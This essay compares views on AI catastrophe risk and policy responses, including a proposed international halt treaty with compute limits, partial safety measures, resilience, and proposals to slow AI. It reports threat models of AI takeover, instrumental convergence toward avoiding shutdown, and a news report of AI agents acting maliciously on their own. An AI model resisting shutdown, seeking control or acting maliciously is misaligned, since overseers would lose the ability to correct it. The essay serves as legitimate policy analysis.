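In a July 2025 interview included in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun explained his confidence. He expects engineers to give advanced AI systems objectives and guardrails that the systems cannot break, which would make them "safe by construction". He compared the chance of an AI system harming at least some people to the chance of your next flight blowing up, which is tiny because engineers have spent decades making aircraft reliable.

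But nobody has yet done the equivalent work for advanced AI. LeCun admitted that designing the guardrails was "not a solved problem", though he thought it was feasible. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, pointed out that governments regulate aircraft far more strictly than AI. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems go through careful testing, and that chatbots don't need it because they can do so little harm.

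The guardrails belong to a new design that LeCun favours. He said that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, don't have such objectives, but he thought they could never reach human-level intelligence because they are poor at planning, reasoning and understanding the physical world. His view of their limits is less reassuring after the autumn of 2026, when, as Constantin reports, Christiano could point to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. LeCun had called mathematics a special case, so the results don't refute his point about the physical world. But if companies reach dangerous abilities with their present methods, guardrails in a different design won't protect anyone.

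In Info-Tech Research Group's *Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy says that companies are close to building superintelligence and that keeping it safe forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. On this view, *f* is almost zero for technical safety research but could be very high for a ban. He hopes that the people running AI companies will see that they can't win and will build only narrow tools, such as systems for studying proteins. He thinks these tools would bring most of the benefits.

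Yampolskiy's estimate of the risk of extinction is so high partly because he doubts that people will stop trying to build superintelligence. That is different from doubting that stopping would work, so the interviewer was wrong to introduce him as believing that we can do nothing to prevent extinction. Yampolskiy is also remarkably confident, since his estimate leaves a combined chance of one in 10,000 that his argument is mistaken or that the world decides not to build superintelligence.

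Someone who thought LeCun and Yampolskiy equally likely to be right would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 50%. That figure wouldn't help them choose between funding research and campaigning for a ban, because the research would be very promising if LeCun is right and useless if Yampolskiy is.

### Tools and agents

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. About two-thirds were academics and a tenth were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey.

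| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

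Respondents who thought of AI as a tool tended to think that we could turn it off and that others overstated the risks. Those who expected AI to seek control tended to think that researchers should worry. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Many people don't fit neatly into either. At least a fifth of respondents, for example, must have agreed both that people overstate catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them.

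The statement about turning AI off is close to a question about tractability. Someone who agrees with it thinks an easy remedy exists, so they can accept that AI might misbehave and still give catastrophe a low probability. But Field didn't ask for opinions on particular policies or, despite the paper's title, for probabilities.

Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the research. In the survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it. Respondents' opinions hardly changed when Field gave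 them short passages to read, including some on AI risk, so ignorance probably isn't the main explanation for scepticism.

### Three programmes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. William MacAskill, who made the case for strong longtermism with Greaves, prefers to combine many partial measures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, want to make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it.

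| Programme | Probability | Badness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Near certainty if anyone builds superintelligence soon | Everyone dies | Only a halt would remove much of the risk |
| Many partial measures | 1% to 40% for an AI takeover | Very high, but other dangers, such as coups, matter too | Each measure removes a little |
| Resilience | Nobody can estimate it well enough to guide policy | Mostly harms that society can survive | Defences work against many dangers, while bans may backfire |

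### An international halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that any outcome short of an effective treaty to shut AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

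Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, have drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training an AI system with more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Training with more than 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in monitored buildings. The coalition could impose sanctions on countries that refused to stop and, if those failed, disrupt their projects.

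The coalition would also restrict research, because better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After ten years at that rate, a system that now takes 10^24 calculations would take about one 59,000th as many, and inspectors could no longer find every dangerous computer. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a long halt work.

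Some advocates of a halt argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, because governments strictly control other risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

That comparison leaves out what people would lose by waiting. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last decades. If safe superintelligence could prevent half of the current 62 million deaths a year, waiting 26 years would allow about as many deaths as the halt prevented. A halt could still be worth it for someone who counts only people now alive, but its length would matter a great deal.

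Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt is missing. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. A deal between the two countries might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. MacAskill adds that a badly run halt could do harm by letting slower companies catch up, leaving more companies in the race when it ended.

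Yudkowsky and Soares reply that leaders could agree to a halt if they understood the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, they cite treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents for checking that countries comply. On this account, *f* depends on what leaders believe about *p*, because leaders who expect extinction would accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. The book could therefore make a treaty more feasible even if its estimate of the risk is too high.

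### Many partial measures

Several critics think the book is too confident. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that the book's conclusion depends on disputed questions. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book less coherent than its authors' earlier work and points out that the research and policies needed depend on how one expects a takeover to happen.

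Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised MacAskill's review of the book in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill responded by recommending "everything and the kitchen sink" as an alternative, including technical research, regulation and ways to slow the burst of progress that may follow once AI can do AI research. His best guess is that this burst would compress three to five years of progress into one year. In that case, people might be able to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

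MacAskill worries that calls for a ban drive people away from easier improvements. He recalls trying to persuade someone who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety. He failed because the person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, which they thought would never happen.

The choice between campaigning for a halt and funding partial measures depends little on the size of the risk, *p*. Suppose a treaty would remove 90% of the risk, while the campaign's money, if spent on partial measures, would remove 1% of it. The campaign is then better only if it raises the chance of a treaty by more than 1.1 percentage points, whether the risk is 5% or 95%. The size of the risk matters more when deciding whether to accept the drawbacks of a halt.

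People who disagree about *p* often also disagree about *f*. Yudkowsky's *p* is high because he thinks partial measures achieve almost nothing, so he would campaign for a treaty even if the odds were very poor. MacAskill said he knew nobody who put the risk at 10% and thought that only a global moratorium could reduce it. Scher and colleagues come close to that position, since they argue from a 10% risk and call a halt the only acceptable solution, but they think the risk is higher than 10%.

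Bensinger compares accepting a 10% risk to putting your family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. This is a good reason to want a lower risk, but it doesn't show that partial measures can't lower it. He argues for that separately, saying that slower AI progress would help only as much as giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure that all the work people could do, with extra time and help from AI, would be too little. MacAskill's argument is stronger, because when nobody knows how much work is enough, doing more raises the chance of doing enough. Bensinger's argument succeeds only if the problem is so hard that no realistic amount of extra work would matter.

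The two sides also agreed on more than Bensinger had realized. He had thought MacAskill opposed government monitoring of computing power, but MacAskill supports it. After discussing the review with Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, Bensinger concluded that MacAskill probably shared most of the views that mattered for policy, including that AI companies were being reckless and that the world might need a slowdown. Bensinger said this agreement mattered far more to him than whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher.

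Another critic of the book, who also favours many partial measures, put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, by multiplying five probabilities:

- 90% that people build superintelligent AI with goals
- 30% that ordinary training leaves it catastrophically misaligned
- 30% that better alignment methods also fail
- 40% that people don't shut AI down after a frightening near miss
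- 80% that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone

Without better methods or a shutdown, the same estimate would be about 22%, so this critic expects these two countermeasures to remove 88% of the risk. If better methods help but governments ignore near misses, the estimate is 6.5%.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that near misses would prevent a catastrophe, because the near misses would come from weaker AI systems and governments might respond with rules that let the leading companies carry on. Axios noted in September 2026 that AI agents had already acted maliciously on their own, and companies did not stop building them. But the critic meant disasters worse than Chernobyl, and nobody knows how governments would respond to those.

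### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new tools. They expect people to keep control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do, and they reject the view of AI that makes a halt seem necessary.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting many defences outside the AI system. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user plans to send it to customers or to victims of fraud, so email filters and other security measures can stop the fraud more easily than the model can. They also recommend reporting AI accidents, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders use AI to find software faults. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved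 companies, partly because the limit would be hard to enforce and partly because a fault in one widely used system could then hurt everybody.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that forecasters have no record of similar events from which to calculate a rate, and no accepted theory from which to derive one. That leaves personal judgement, which the paper considers too weak a basis for policies that restrict people's freedom. The surveys of AI researchers support this argument to some extent, since a small change in wording doubled the median answer.

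However, a decision about a halt implies a probability even when nobody names one. Suppose a halt would certainly prevent extinction but would do as much harm as 80 million deaths. A government that rejects the halt, counting only people now alive, is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this conclusion because they doubt that such restrictions would work. Their case against a halt therefore depends more on *f* than on their criticism of forecasts.

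Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies favour the attacker. For example, defending everyone against a new biological weapon may be much harder than making one. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a few months or years. Resilience also requires survivors, so a society that recovers well from cyberattacks and recessions might still have no defence against extinction.

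Slow adoption may not protect much against a takeover either. Patel reports Christiano's argument that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control. If so, the danger could arrive before most businesses had changed how they work. Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when the pace of AI progress had doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a gap, and they may be right about the economy even if they are wrong about takeover.

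### Is slowing AI feasible?

Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it as infeasible without enough thought. Societies have held back other technologies that promised large benefits, including human genetic modification and nuclear power. Grace also questioned the idea that countries must race, because a country gains nothing by being first to build something that kills its own people. The past examples of restraint are enough to show that nobody should set *f* for a slowdown to zero without an argument, but they don't prove that governments could stop AI, which may offer much larger military and commercial advantages.

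The idea is much less marginal now. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law, and in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The forecasters gave even odds that a Western government would restrict an AI launch by 2030, which is a much smaller step than a ban. Even a complete American ban might gain only the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated, unless other countries joined.

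On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

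Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text. So the limit might change how companies make AI more powerful without slowing them much. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, which is a problem for any treaty that relies mainly on counting calculations.

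Christiano wants a more limited pause. Constantin reports that he thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which would take months, possibly a year. Otherwise, a company that later slowed down for safety could lose its lead to whoever had stolen its work. Better security alone wouldn't make any AI system safer, but it could raise the *f* of a later slowdown. Christiano admitted that few people share his view, though he thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.
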